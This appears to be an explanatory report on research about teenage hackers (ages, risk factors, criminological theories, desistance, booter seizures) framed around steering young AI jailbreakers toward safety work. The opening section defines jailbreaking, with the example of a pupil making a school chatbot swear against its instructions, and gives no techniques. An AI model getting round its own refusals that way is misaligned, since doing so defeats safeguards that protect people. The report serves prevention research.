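# Steering young AI jailbreakers toward safety work: lessons from the criminology of teenage hackers

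## Who are young hackers and hobbyist jailbreakers?

Companies that develop AI models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon or a computer virus, and often add filters as well. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model produce output these safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a pupil who gets a school's homework chatbot to swear, despite its instructions never to do so, has jailbroken it. That does little harm, but people can use the same persistence to try to get past refusals that protect others from serious harm.

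Some teenagers jailbreak AI models for fun, much as others break into computers. Criminologists have studied young hackers for years, and police forces have tried to deter them with arrests, warnings, workshops and mentoring. That research covers people who hack computers and networks, so its value for AI companies depends on how similar young jailbreakers are to young hackers.

A hobbyist jailbreaker jailbreaks AI models out of curiosity, for the challenge or for status, not as a job or mainly to cause harm. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find and fix its weaknesses. AI companies employ people to do this and sometimes invite outsiders. Criminals who jailbreak a model usually care only about the output. A fraudster, for example, wants the text of a convincing scam and would be just as happy to get it without a jailbreak.

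The prompts alone might not be enough to tell these people apart. They differ in their aims and in whether the system's owner gave permission, and only the permission is easy to check. People also move between groups. A hobbyist who reports a working jailbreak to the developer under published rules is doing something close to red teaming. Posting it on a public forum makes it available to people with other purposes. Whether jailbreaking breaks any law is a separate question.

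### What young hackers usually do

Hacking is a cyber-dependent crime, meaning one that people can commit only with computers. Other examples are spreading malware (harmful software) and denial-of-service attacks. *Helping you choose the right and legal path*, a guide from the National Crime Agency, the UK body that fights serious and organised crime, defines cyber-dependent crimes as those in which the device is both the tool and the target. Email fraud falls outside this definition because people can also commit fraud without computers, so it is usually called cyber-enabled crime. A cyber-dependent offence can be simple to commit. In one of the agency's examples under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the UK's main hacking law, a person called Adam watches a friend type a password, remembers it, and later logs in to read the friend's messages.

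Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, take hardly more skill than Adam's, because websites called booters sell them to customers who need no technical skill. The National Crime Agency calls booters "an attractive entry-level cyber crime". Young customers typically use them to knock an opponent out of an online game. Many first encounter the attacks as victims, according to the agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022), an intelligence assessment based on police cases and on academic and industry reporting. The assessment is inconsistent about how many of these gamers do not know that they are committing a crime, giving the number as "some" on one page, "most" on another and "a minority" on a third.

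In 2014, UK police arrested 22 people in an operation against buyers of Blackshades, a remote-access tool that lets one person watch and control another's computer. Those arrested had an average age of 18, and the youngest buyer was 12, according to Wired-Gov's *Campaign targets UK’s youngest cyber criminals*.

Schools are another common target, partly because they are close at hand. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined 215 reports of insider data breaches in the education sector between January 2022 and August 2024 and found that students caused 57 per cent of them (ICO, *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks*, 2025). Thirty per cent of the incidents involved stolen login details, and students were responsible for nearly all of those, often after guessing a weak password or finding it on a piece of paper.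 Only 5 per cent of the incidents involved sophisticated techniques. These figures cover only insider breaches, not all attacks on schools.

Young hackers can do considerable damage with little skill. In one of the regulator's cases, a student used a staff login to get into a college system that held the personal information of more than 9,000 people, including health and safeguarding records. The student viewed, changed or deleted some of it. In another case, three pupils in Year 11 (aged 15 or 16) broke into their school's information system with password-cracking tools from the internet. They told the school they were interested in cyber security and wanted to test their skills.

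Cheating in games is a borderline case. Cyber Choices is the national programme that tries to keep people away from computer crime. Its flyer for parents, *Know their digital world* (2026), lists "Cheating/Modding online games" among cyber-dependent offences, next to hacking. Modding means altering a game or adding content to it. Four years earlier, the National Crime Agency, which coordinates the programme, described modding as a legal grey area that mostly concerns copyright. Some publishers ban players for modding, while others provide tools for it. A survey that counts modding as cybercrime will therefore find many more young offenders than one that leaves it out.

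### How old they are

Many of the people in police records of low-level hacking are teenagers. The average suspect in the National Crime Agency's cybercrime investigations in 2015 was 17, compared with 37 in its drugs cases and 39 in its economic crime cases (Help Net Security, *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?*). *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023) also gives an average age of 17 for the people UK police warned, visited or invited to workshops. The customers of one booter, Lizard Stresser, whom officers visited in 2015 had an average age of 19.

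Young hackers presumably commit their first offences before their first contact with the police, but the evidence on this is weak. In 2022 the National Crime Agency judged it a "realistic possibility" that most young offenders in the UK were between 13 and 17 when they started. The agency uses that phrase for a probability of about 40 to 50 per cent.

The most detailed British figures come from the National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026), which covers 1,041 people whom police forces referred to the national programme between December 2017 and April 2025. Of these, 842 were under 18 at referral. The largest group, 371 people, was aged 14 or 15, and 262 were younger than 14. According to the ICO, the youngest child referred in 2024 was seven. According to the agency's 2022 assessment, girls were less than 1 per cent of referrals, although they made up about 40 per cent of the UK's gamers.

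The security company Orange Cyberdefense found a very different age pattern in 418 police actions against cybercrime announced by authorities worldwide between 2021 and mid-2025. Its *Calculated, profit-seeking cybercrime activity peaks at 35-44 years old* reports that offenders aged 35 to 44 were the largest group, at 37 per cent, and that under 5 per cent were aged 12 to 17. The company presents this as a correction to the popular image of the teenage hacker.

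| Age | People referred in the UK, 2017–2025 (National Crime Agency) | Offenders in announced police actions, 2021–2025 (Orange Cyberdefense) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 81% | under 5% |
| 18 to 24 | 14% | 21% |
| 25 and over | 5% | about 75% |
| Number of people | 1,041 | 193 |

The two columns hardly conflict, because each counts people selected in a different way. Police refer people to the British programme because they seem to be at risk of committing hacking offences or have committed minor ones. The programme takes adults, but much of its material is for the young. The company's list starts from public announcements, which police make when they arrest an extortion gang but seldom when they talk to a 14-year-old boy and his parents. Diana Selck-Paulsson, a researcher at the company, writes in an extract published by The Hacker News (2026) that the dataset probably contains too few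 minors, because the law often shields them from prosecution and publicity. According to the extract, the analysts had verified ages for only 193 offenders.

The offences also differ by age. Among offenders aged 18 to 24 in that dataset, hacking was the most common offence, at 30 per cent. Among those aged 35 to 44, extortion was the most common, at 22 per cent, followed by malware and espionage, while hacking made up 10 per cent. If those are percentages of people, the younger group contains about twelve hackers and the older about seven, even though the older group is nearly twice as large. The company's figures are good evidence that adults commit most cybercrime for profit, but we can learn little from them about who buys an attack from a booter to win a game.

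A broad definition of cybercrime raises the age further. Spanish police arrested or investigated 19,876 people for cybercrime in 2025, and La Moncloa's *In 2025, cybercrime accounted for almost 20% of all crime in Spain* (2026) describes the typical suspect as a man aged between 26 and 40. Only 23.7 per cent of the suspects were in that age band, however. The Spanish count covers many kinds of offence, including those against intellectual property.

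Dutch figures show how much police counts of cybercrime leave out. WODC (2024), the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, asked a random sample of people aged 10 to 23 about their own offences in the previous twelve months. Three per cent of those aged 10 to 12, 7 per cent of those aged 12 to 18 and 5.1 per cent of those aged 18 to 23 reported committing cybercrime. Most of it was minor, and only 0.2 per cent of those aged 12 to 18 reported something as serious as sending a virus. Still, 7 per cent of Dutch teenagers is tens of thousands of people. In the same year, 2023, Dutch police recorded 336 suspects of all ages in ordinary cybercrime cases, and 370 in 2025, according to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Voortgangsbrief integrale aanpak cybercrime* (2026), a progress letter to parliament.

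British surveys suggest a similar scale, though their figures too depend on how the offences are defined. The ICO reports that about 5 per cent of 14-year-olds admit to hacking. According to the National Crime Agency, one in five children aged 10 to 16 does something illegal online, but the illegal acts it describes include buying something in a game without the account holder's permission.

Dutch police now worry about a more serious group, a new generation of Western data and cryptocurrency thieves. DutchNews' *Cybercrime and online fraud hit 2.5 million people in 2025* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Stan Duijf, who leads the police's work on cybercrime, put their ages at 11 to 25. This range doesn't show how common each age is, and a single 11-year-old would be enough to set its lower end.

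None of these figures includes people who jailbreak AI models, so it would be a mistake to assume that they share the booter customers' average age of 17.

### How researchers measure whether young hackers stop

Studies of young hackers rely on three yardsticks, and each of them misses something.

Self-reported offending is what people admit when researchers ask them. It includes acts that the police never hear about. In the Dutch survey, the share of young people who reported an offence of any kind was ten times the share whom police had registered as suspects. But self-reports miss people who do not answer, and they are inaccurate when people lie or forget. Bada and colleagues had letters sent to 182 people who had received a warning, a police visit or a workshop in the UK, promising anonymity and offering small gifts. Only 23 people responded, about one in eight. The response rate was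 19 per cent among people who had attended the agency's workshops and 7 per cent among the customers from one booter operation. A teenager who is still buying attacks has good reason to ignore a letter forwarded by the police, so the people who replied may well be better behaved than those who did not. The researchers warn against generalising from the replies.

Proven reoffending means a new offence that the justice system has recorded. Researchers can look it up for everyone in a programme, including those who would never fill in a questionnaire. It excludes undetected offences, which is a significant limitation for hacking. The National Crime Agency acknowledges that police may detect and charge computer offences less often than common crimes. On this measure, a boy who leaves a programme better at hiding his offences looks the same as one who has stopped offending. The results also depend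 on the length of the follow-up. The UK's Ministry of Justice normally counts new offences over one year and then allows another six months for cases to reach the record, whereas the National Crime Agency followed some people for nearly eight years and others for a few months.

Researchers can count attacks without relying on confessions or police records. For example, they can measure how many denial-of-service attacks hit a country each week before and after police seize a booter. These counts reflect the behaviour of many offenders, including those nobody has identified, but do not show which offenders changed. If attacks fall by half, half of the customers may have given up, a few heavy customers may have lost their supplier for a month, or some customers may have switched to a kind of attack that the instruments do not detect.

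Even a perfect measurement would leave open whether the programme caused the result. Researchers also need a comparison group of similar people who did not receive the intervention, to show what would have happened without it. In an example from outside hacking, *Reoffending behaviour after support from HMPPS CFO Activity Hubs* (2026), by the UK government's Justice Data Lab, examined men who had used support centres for offenders. Within a year, 26 out of every 100 had committed a proven reoffence, compared with 24 out of every 100 in a comparison group of similar men. Without that comparison, the result could have passed for a success, because 74 out of every 100 men who used the centres had no proven reoffence.

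It is especially hard to tell whether an intervention worked with teenagers, because many would have stopped anyway as they grew older. The British workshops are also voluntary, and young participants have to bring a parent or carer, so those who attend may already have more support at home than those who stay away. The National Crime Agency had no matched comparison group for its 1,041 people. It compared their record with national reoffending rates, which cover people with quite different offences and histories, and it makes no causal claim. Bada and colleagues recommend a randomised trial, in which chance decides who attends a workshop and who receives only a letter or a visit. Any differences between the two groups at the outset would then be due to chance, and in a large enough trial they would probably be small.

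## Why do teenagers start hacking, and why do most stop?

Most young hackers seem to start with an interest in computers rather than crime. Loggen, Moneva and Leukfeldt reviewed 86 documents, published up to February 2022, on hacking, malware and denial-of-service attacks, and found a common path. A child becomes interested in technology and plays online games, then meets people who hack, learns from them, and eventually breaks the law.

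### The usual path

Leukfeldt and colleagues interviewed 22 criminal hackers from the Netherlands and the UK, 15 of whom the police had caught. Most had used computers from an early age and remained preoccupied with them through early adolescence. Hackers often build up their skills in their youth, for instance by hacking games, according to *Jong op het verkeerde pad* ("Young on the wrong path"), a study of young people's criminal careers for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre (Middeldorp, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2025). Online games also introduce young hackers to players who already know how to cheat or knock an opponent offline.

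These other players can pass on tools and tricks, and the view that using them is funny or impressive. But some of the people Leukfeldt's team interviewed had learned mostly on their own, using YouTube, Google and forums. Whichever way the interviewees learned, they experimented with their new skills, and the line between legal and illegal became blurred. For example, someone might practise guessing passwords on their own computer and then try it on a classmate's account, which is an offence without the classmate's permission.

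Parental oversight, their own ethics, and encouragement from friends seemed to influence whether young hackers kept offending. Those who continued could gain a reputation and sometimes moved on to hacking for money. The National Crime Agency likewise judges that recognition and a sense of belonging are probably key reasons young people go on to commit further offences. *Assessing the Factors Associated With the Detection of Juvenile Hacking Behaviors* (Lee and Holt, 2020) cites interview research that puts the start of hacking in early adolescence, about when other antisocial behaviour begins.

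Researchers reconstructed this path by working backward from hackers, so it is much less useful for predicting what a child who likes games will go on to do. The National Crime Agency points out that the vast majority of online gamers never move on to cybercrime. So many boys play online games that almost every young hacker will have a history of gaming, whether or not it contributed to the hacking.

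### Which teenagers are most at risk

A risk factor is a characteristic more common among people who offend, whether or not it causes the offending. Loggen and colleagues found 27 risk factors for starting cyber-dependent crime that were consistent across the literature. The most significant were being young, being male, having low self-control, having friends who break rules, and using the internet often.

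Wissink, Standaert and colleagues (2023), in *Risk factors for juvenile cybercrime*, measured how strong such relationships are. Their meta-analysis, which pools earlier results, includes ten studies of hacking with 72,218 young people in total. The average age in each study was between 12 and 23. They expressed each relationship as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

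| Risk factor | Correlation with hacking (r) |
|---|---|
| Friends who break rules or laws | 0.335 |
| Earlier rule-breaking online | 0.299 |
| Low moral standards | 0.233 |
| Low self-control | 0.127 |
| Earlier rule-breaking offline | 0.119 |
| Preoccupation with computers | 0.062 |

Squaring the correlations shows that having such friends statistically accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in hacking, and low self-control for under 2 per cent. A school could not use any of these factors to pick out its future hackers.

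Some factors correlated more strongly with hacking at younger ages. The correlation with low self-control was 0.235 among middle and high school pupils but only 0.064 among university students. Computer skills had a small correlation with hacking among school pupils (0.114) and practically none among university students (0.002). Skill may matter less at university because most students there have enough to guess a password, while some younger pupils lack the skill to hack anything.

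The meta-analysis has important limits. Wissink and colleagues included only correlations that took one factor at a time, so some of the relationships may overlap. The studies date from 2006 to 2018, and more than half of the samples came from the United States. According to Kim, Leban and Lee (2024), in *Theoretical Explanations of the Development of Youth Hacking*, most studies of what predicts hacking are also cross-sectional, meaning they question people only once. Such a study cannot show whether a teenager's friends led him into hacking or he befriended them because he already hacked.

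*Intention to hack?* (Aiken and colleagues, 2024), a later survey of 3,985 people aged 16 to 19 in nine European countries, suggests that teenagers who break rules offline are more likely to hack, as are males and older teenagers. About one in six participants had hacked, and about 2 per cent did so often or very often. Its statistical model accounted for 33.6 per cent of the variation in hacking, a high share for this kind of research.

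### Five theories and what each would have us do

Criminologists explain these patterns with several theories, most of which they developed for offline crime. The choice of theory matters because a response that makes sense under one can be useless or harmful under another.

**Low self-control.** Gottfredson and Hirschi's general theory of crime traces offending to low self-control, which they attribute to ineffective parenting in childhood. People with little self-control act on impulse and give little weight to later consequences, so crime attracts them as a quick and easy source of satisfaction. If the theory is right, warning a 16-year-old about prison will have little effect. Supporting parents when their children are small, supervising teenagers more closely, and making offences harder to commit on impulse would work better.

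The data give this theory modest support. *Primary drivers for teenagers' illegal hacking, as evidenced by criminological literature* (Savka, 2025), a review in a student journal, found that eight of ten recent studies approached hacking through self-control. But half of the ten relied on the same international survey, which dates from 2005 to 2007, and one of these, by Guo and Wang, applied machine learning to the survey and found that self-control was only a weak risk factor. Low self-control seems a better explanation for guessing a teacher's password than for spending months learning to break into networks, which takes patience.

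Akers's social learning theory holds that people learn crime from others by spending time with offenders, picking up attitudes that favour crime, imitating what they see, and being rewarded for offending. In hacking, the reward might be praise on a forum. An intervention should therefore change who young hackers spend time with and what earns them rewards, for instance by introducing a mentor or recognising legal work. The theory also implies that putting young hackers together is risky, since they could learn to offend from each other.

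This theory has the best support of the five. Having friends who break rules is the strongest risk factor in the meta-analysis, and many of the hackers in the interviews describe learning from others. Only four of Savka's ten studies considered friends' influence, but none found evidence against it. The main doubt is whether friends' behaviour causes the hacking, since young people choose their friends, and those who report on their friends' behaviour may assume that it resembles their own. The theory also fits teenagers who learned alone less well, though strangers' videos and forum posts may have taught them some of the same attitudes.

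Low self-control and social learning might also work together. An impulsive boy may be more likely to make friends with hackers, who then teach him. *The psychological correlates of cybercrime offending* (2025) examines both factors together in survey data on 1,240 young people from the general Dutch population. It uses logistic regression, which can estimate the link between one factor and serious cyber-dependent crime while holding others constant. This improves on separate correlations, but serious offences are rare. At the rate found in the WODC survey, a sample of 1,240 would contain two or three people who had done something as serious as sending a virus in the past year. Results from a survey of this size therefore depend heavily on how broadly the researchers define a serious offence and how many years they ask about.

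The sociologist David Matza argued in the 1960s that most young offenders share most of society's values and drift in and out of crime without committing to it, using excuses to suspend those values for a while. A young hacker might think that nobody was hurt, or that a company with such poor security deserved it. If Matza is right, an intervention should challenge the excuse, for example by describing the victim or explaining the law. It can be brief because most young offenders have no criminal way of life to give up.

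The evidence for drift in ordinary youth crime is good. The Home Office followed people aged 10 to 25 in England and Wales for four years. About 22 per cent admitted an offence in a single year, but 49 per cent admitted at least one over the four years. If the same people had offended every year, the second figure would also have been about 22 per cent. The blurred line that young people described in the interviews about hacking also fits the theory well. The correlation between hacking and low moral standards is harder to interpret. It could mean that hackers hold different values from other teenagers, which would count against drift, or that they answer questions about morality with the same excuses they use for hacking.

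According to **deterrence theory**, people weigh the benefits of an offence against the punishment they expect, which depends on its certainty (how likely it is) and its severity. In a simple calculation, doubling the chance of a fine deters as much as doubling the fine. Research on ordinary crime has generally found that certainty matters more than severity, and that offenders respond to the chance of punishment as they perceive it. So police should concentrate on making detection more likely, or at least more visible, before asking for longer sentences.

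Hackers are very unlikely to be caught. Judging by the Dutch survey and police figures for 2023, a teenager who committed cybercrime that year probably had well under a 2 per cent chance of becoming a suspect. Weulen Kranenbarg, writing for the Confederation of European Probation (CEP), says that the anonymity of the internet may also change how offenders perceive the consequences. Still, Loggen and colleagues found that weighing drawbacks against benefits influences whether hackers stop, so at least some of them respond to risk. More direct evidence is needed to show how they respond to actual arrests and sentences.

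According to labelling theory, when police, courts or teachers treat a teenager who has broken a rule as a criminal, they make it harder for him to return to a normal life, and he begins to behave in line with the label. Theorists call the original rule-breaking primary deviance and the later behaviour secondary deviance. The theory implies that police should keep minor offenders out of court and avoid giving them a criminal record. This conflicts with deterrence, because a highly publicised arrest might frighten other teenagers but make the arrested one more likely to reoffend. Among hackers, an arrest might also raise someone's status with friends.

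Labelling may be the least tested of the five as an explanation for hacking. Earlier online rule-breaking correlates with hacking, which is consistent with labelling but also with some teenagers simply having low self-control throughout. Researchers can't test labelling just by comparing prosecuted hackers with others, because police are more likely to prosecute the worst offenders. They need to follow the same people for years and know how they behaved before anyone caught them. *Causes and Impact of Offending and Criminal Justice Pathways* (2022) does this for youth crime in general. It uses the Edinburgh Study of Youth Transitions and Crime, which has followed around 4,300 people who started secondary school in 1998, to examine how contact with the justice system affected their later lives. Middeldorp and colleagues say there is little such research on cybercriminals.

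Some of the theories are compatible, since people may start hacking for one reason and stop for another. *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* (2024) matches theories to starting, continuing and stopping. Most of the evidence on risk factors concerns starting, and much less is known about why young hackers stop.

### The age at which they stop

Desistance is the process by which a person stops offending and stays stopped. For crime in general, the share of people who offend rises from late childhood, peaks between 15 and 19, and falls in the early twenties, a pattern called the age-crime curve. The psychologist Terrie Moffitt explained the curve by distinguishing a large group who offend only in adolescence from a small group who start in childhood and continue as adults. Later studies found more varied patterns, including people who start offending only as adults.

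The best-known figures for hackers come from a 2013 study by Ruiter and Bernaards, which Middeldorp and colleagues summarise in their review for the Dutch government. The study used official records on 323 criminal hackers. For 76 per cent of them, criminal activity peaked at around age 20 and then declined. About 4 per cent (about 13 people) still had a raised risk of committing crime later in life. The remaining fifth were in neither group.

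Press coverage has made these findings sound more precise than they are. Red Hot Cyber's *Digital Crime Among Teenagers* (2025) reported that around 4 per cent continue to commit digital crimes after age 20, but the Dutch review's figure is for crime in general. The article also put the peak age for young offenders between 17 and 20. The closest figures in the review are for serious violence, which peaked at 17 to 19 in some years and at 20 and 21 in others.

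Official records are also a poor guide to when hackers stop, since those who disappear from them may only have become better at avoiding detection. Surveys can reach some of these people. The Millennium Cohort Study follows thousands of children born in the UK around 2000. At 14, one in 20 of about 11,000 participants said they had hacked or tried to hack a computer in the past year, more than the 3 per cent who smoked regularly, according to SiliconANGLE's *UK study finds that hacking is more popular among teens than sex* (2018). But the question was very broad. It covered anyone who had "accessed, or hacked into, someone else’s computer, e-mail or social networking account" without permission, according to *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Adolescent Delinquency*, so a girl who read her sister's messages on an unlocked laptop could truthfully have said yes.

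*Cyber offending predictors and pathways in middle adolescence* (Maras, Sweiry and colleagues, 2024) used the same cohort to study how cyber offending develops. The persistence rate given for the cohort between the ages of 14 and 17, based on self-reports, is 1.14 per cent. This figure is second-hand, and it is unclear what it is a percentage of. If it is the share of all participants who reported offending at both ages, then a little under a quarter of the 14-year-old hackers were still offending at 17 (1.14 divided by 5 is about 0.23). If it is the share of the 14-year-old hackers, then almost all of them had stopped, and only about six people had continued. The first reading seems more likely. On either reading, most had stopped or no longer admitted to it.

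Most 14-year-old hackers stop by 17, while the hackers in the Dutch police records were most active at around 20. Both findings can be true because the survey's broad question mostly captured minor acts, whereas police records contain more serious ones. New offenders also start as others stop, so the total can keep rising even if most people offend only briefly.

Why teenagers stop hacking is less clear. Loggen and colleagues name maturing as an influence, along with weighing the drawbacks and benefits. Maturing could mean better self-control, new friends, a job, or less free time.

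### Why any programme looks successful

Natural desistance, meaning that people stop without any intervention, makes it very easy to overrate a programme. Suppose police invite 100 hackers aged 14 to a workshop that has no effect, and about 23 of them are still hacking at 17. The police could truthfully announce that three-quarters of participants had given up hacking. A better workshop that reduced the number who continue by a third, to about 15, would have about 85 apparent successes instead of 77. Only about eight people would have stopped because of the workshop, and nobody could detect that effect without a comparison group.

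The timing of referrals adds to the problem. Police tend to meet teenagers just after an unusually bad spell, and a more ordinary one tends to follow. A boy who attacked his school's network five times in March will probably attack it less often in April, whether or not an officer visits him.

Age can also make a good programme look bad. If serious hacking increases until about 20, some participants who join at 14 may do more of it over the next few years even if the programme helped them. A comparison group therefore has to be similar to the participants in age as well as history.

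When most participants would stop hacking within a few years anyway, a programme's main benefit may be that they stop sooner and do less damage in the meantime. For the same reason, a punishment that follows them into adulthood could easily do more harm than good. This argument is weaker for the minority who persist, and they can be responsible for much of the damage. Middeldorp and colleagues followed 513,148 Dutch pupils for 11 years after primary school, and the 1 per cent with the most police suspicions accounted for 44 per cent of the estimated costs of the group's crime. Those figures cover all types of crime, and hacking may be less concentrated or more so.

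### Why a profit motive may matter

Hackers who are motivated by money may be more likely to persist. Hutchings's *Cybercrime trajectories* describes two paths into crimes against data and financial security, one through hacking and one through fraud. In the Cyber Security Coalition's *Unmasking the offender*, Bekkers similarly treats technical offenders and online fraudsters as two groups with their own profiles and pathways.

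Teenagers who hack out of curiosity probably need different treatment from those who hack for money. A curious teenager can satisfy that curiosity legally, on a practice system or in a course. Someone who earns money from hacking would lose income by stopping, and a course does not replace it. Curiosity about breaking into things may also fade with age or find an outlet in a job, while the need for money usually grows. For those who hack for money, it may work better to make the crime less lucrative, recover the proceeds, or offer a realistic route to paid work.

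The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The National Crime Agency observed more reoffending among participants in its programme who had certain earlier offences, including some related to fraud. It did not adjust for other differences between participants, and it describes the pattern as exploratory. A past fraud offence is also only a rough sign that someone hacks for money. None of the ten studies of teenagers in Savka's review considered financial gain as a motive.

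The two groups also overlap. Leukfeldt and colleagues found that hacking which began with curiosity could later become more about material gain, so asking about motives only once may miss the change. Many adult offenders may never have been teenage hackers, and a programme for curious 15-year-olds would not reach those who start late. Middeldorp and colleagues report that nearly 80 per cent of first-time offenders in the Netherlands in 2024 were 18 or older, and that people who start late are more likely to specialise in crimes such as fraud.

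## Do arrests, sentences and website seizures deter young hackers?

Arrests, sentences and website seizures may reduce hacking by changing the behaviour of the people the police catch, or by discouraging or obstructing everyone else. The evidence on everyone else is much better, because researchers can use weekly counts of booter attacks to see whether the total changes after a police action.

### Attacks after arrests and sentences

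*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined attacks between June 2016 and April 2019. Its main data came from honeypots, decoy servers that look useful to attackers. Many booters bounce traffic off badly configured servers, which multiplies the traffic and hides its origin. When a booter tries this with a decoy, the decoy records the intended victim. The researchers also collected the running totals of attacks that most booters publish, presumably as advertising.

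They modelled how many attacks to expect each week, given the season and the long-term growth in attacks. The actual count fell significantly below the expected count in five periods, and they matched each period to a known event. In the table, vDOS is a booter and Mirai is a botnet, a network of hijacked devices.

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
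| UK sentence for offences linked to vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| US sentence in the Mirai case, alongside other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Two of the five drops followed sentences, but Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases had no consistent effect. Other sentences preceded no such drop. In April 2017, for example, a British court gave the 19-year-old operator of Titanium Stresser 24 months in custody, later reduced to 21. Customers had reportedly used his booter for 1.7 million attacks, and the press covered the case widely. The vDOS sentence, which did precede a drop, was lighter, at 16 months suspended for two years.

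The vDOS drop also varied oddly by country. Attacks on targets in the UK, where the court sat, fell by 20 per cent, but those on Russian targets fell by 37 per cent, and the United States and Germany saw no significant change. The researchers assume that attackers mostly choose victims in their own country. If so, fear of British courts doesn't explain this pattern well. The larger drop in October 2018 coincided with other events that may have disrupted the market.

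Arrests alone did not clearly work better. None of the five drops came right after the arrests of the alleged operators of vDOS in September 2016 or of Lizard Stresser a month later.

The longest drops followed events that made booters in general harder to find. Customers had compared services on HackForums, and operators had advertised there. The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters, and growth resumed only in March, when one of them returned under a similar name. Taking down Webstresser, then the largest booter, had a much shorter effect. Attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled for four weeks afterwards, probably in reprisal against the Dutch police, who had led that operation.

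These results call for some caution because the researchers looked for unexplained drops and then matched them to events. Police actions were frequent enough that some matches could be coincidences. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, also found less effect from the December 2018 seizures. They used traffic data from two internet providers and an internet exchange, where networks connect to each other. Traffic to the servers that booters misuse fell immediately, but the traffic hitting victims and the number of attacks did not change significantly. Collier and colleagues suggest that this study covered too short a period to account for seasonal changes. If attacks normally rise over Christmas, an unchanged count could hide a real reduction.

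### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of seizures. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains (web addresses) belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. US authorities charged six people, and the National Crime Agency arrested an 18-year-old alleged operator in the UK. On 5 May 2023 a second wave took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had lost a domain in December and come back.

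Some of the researchers had helped the police by testing and ranking booters beforehand. This made them less independent but gave them unusually good data. Anyone who tried to visit a seized site landed on a page the researchers hosted, where they logged 2.7 million visits. They combined these logs with commercial estimates of web traffic, four separate counts of attacks, 1,704 forum posts and about 34,000 messages from booters' channels on the chat app Telegram.

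Many booters returned soon after their websites were seized. After the first wave of seizures, 25 of the 48 came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually under the same name with a different domain ending. The other 23 stayed away. After the second wave, all 11 came back, in a median of 42 hours.

Most of the seized sites' customers did not move to the replacements. The seized sites had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before the first wave, whereas their replacements settled at about 5,000. The researchers estimated the loss at 80 to 90 per cent. Customers had to find the new address and register again, and booters in general were harder to find because a major site that listed them had shut down and search engines showed very few.

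Attacks also fell, but by less. The table gives approximate weekly counts before and after the first wave. The last column converts the coefficients from the study's statistical model into percentages, adjusted for season and the longer trend.

| Source of the count | Before | After | Fall | Fall allowing for season and trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
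| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout, a security company (UDP attacks only) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

Vu and colleagues summarise this as a 20 to 40 per cent fall in attacks worldwide. The fall was statistically significant in all four sources, but only for attacks that use UDP, an internet protocol that booters commonly exploit. Netscout's count of attacks using TCP, the other main protocol, showed no significant change. The honeypots record only reflected attacks, while the booters' totals cover every kind they sell, so 13 per cent may be closer to the overall effect on booter attacks.

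The effect lasted six weeks at most, and the Hopscotch count then rose above its earlier level. The second wave had no significant effect in any of the sources.

Even the six-week fall may not be entirely due to the police. In two of the four sources, attacks also fell significantly around Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. The researchers therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. The 2021 fall also weakens the defence of the 2018 results against Kopp's study, since it shows that attacks do not always rise at Christmas.

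Attacks recovered even though the returned sites had lost most of their visitors. The two largest booters, which carried out more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves of seizures, and small new ones opened. The seizures did lasting damage to the businesses they hit, but many people still wanted to buy attacks.

Attitudes may have changed for longer. Vu and colleagues found that HackForums users expressed more fear of arrest than in research five years earlier, and claimed far less often that booters are legal. Messages on the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months. The day after the first wave of seizures, one operator wrote that the income was too risky to rely on. However, there were few relevant forum posts, and police had spent those five years making arrests and buying search adverts as well as seizing sites.

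### Fake booters run by the police

Before the first wave, the National Crime Agency set up websites that looked like booters but sold no attacks, because it expected customers of the seized sites to look for alternatives. Those who registered on a fake site later saw a warning that buying attacks is illegal, and officers visited a small number of them. In March 2023 the agency announced that it had been running such sites.

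The announcement that police run some booters was meant to undermine trust in the market, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. Customers who know this have to wonder whether the next booter is run by police too, even if it is genuine, so police can make every booter seem riskier without finding its operator.

The fake sites received 7,001 visits in two months. They peaked at 1,234 visits on 30 December 2022, about a third as many as the seized and returned sites together, but were mostly inactive after about a week. Their separate effect on attacks is unknown because they ran alongside the seizures. HackForums users did post warnings about police traps, though one poster thought the criminals would go on making plenty of money.

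Vu and colleagues note that police-run services raise questions of entrapment and iatrogenic harm (harm caused by the intervention itself). Entrapment means inducing someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed. The entrapment objection is strongest when police secretly run a working criminal service and then prosecute its users. It is weaker here because the sites carried out no attacks, the aim was to warn people, and merely registering with a booter is not an offence in the UK. But a curious 13-year-old might find a police site before any real one and learn from it that attacks are for sale. The deception could also make him less willing to trust an officer who later offers help. Visitor numbers alone are not enough to weigh these harms against the benefits.

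### Operation PowerOFF up to 2026

Police have kept seizing booters through an international campaign called Operation PowerOFF. In December 2024 they took down 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action. That month the US Department of Justice announced charges against two alleged operators, one aged 22. US investigators seized nine more domains in May 2025.

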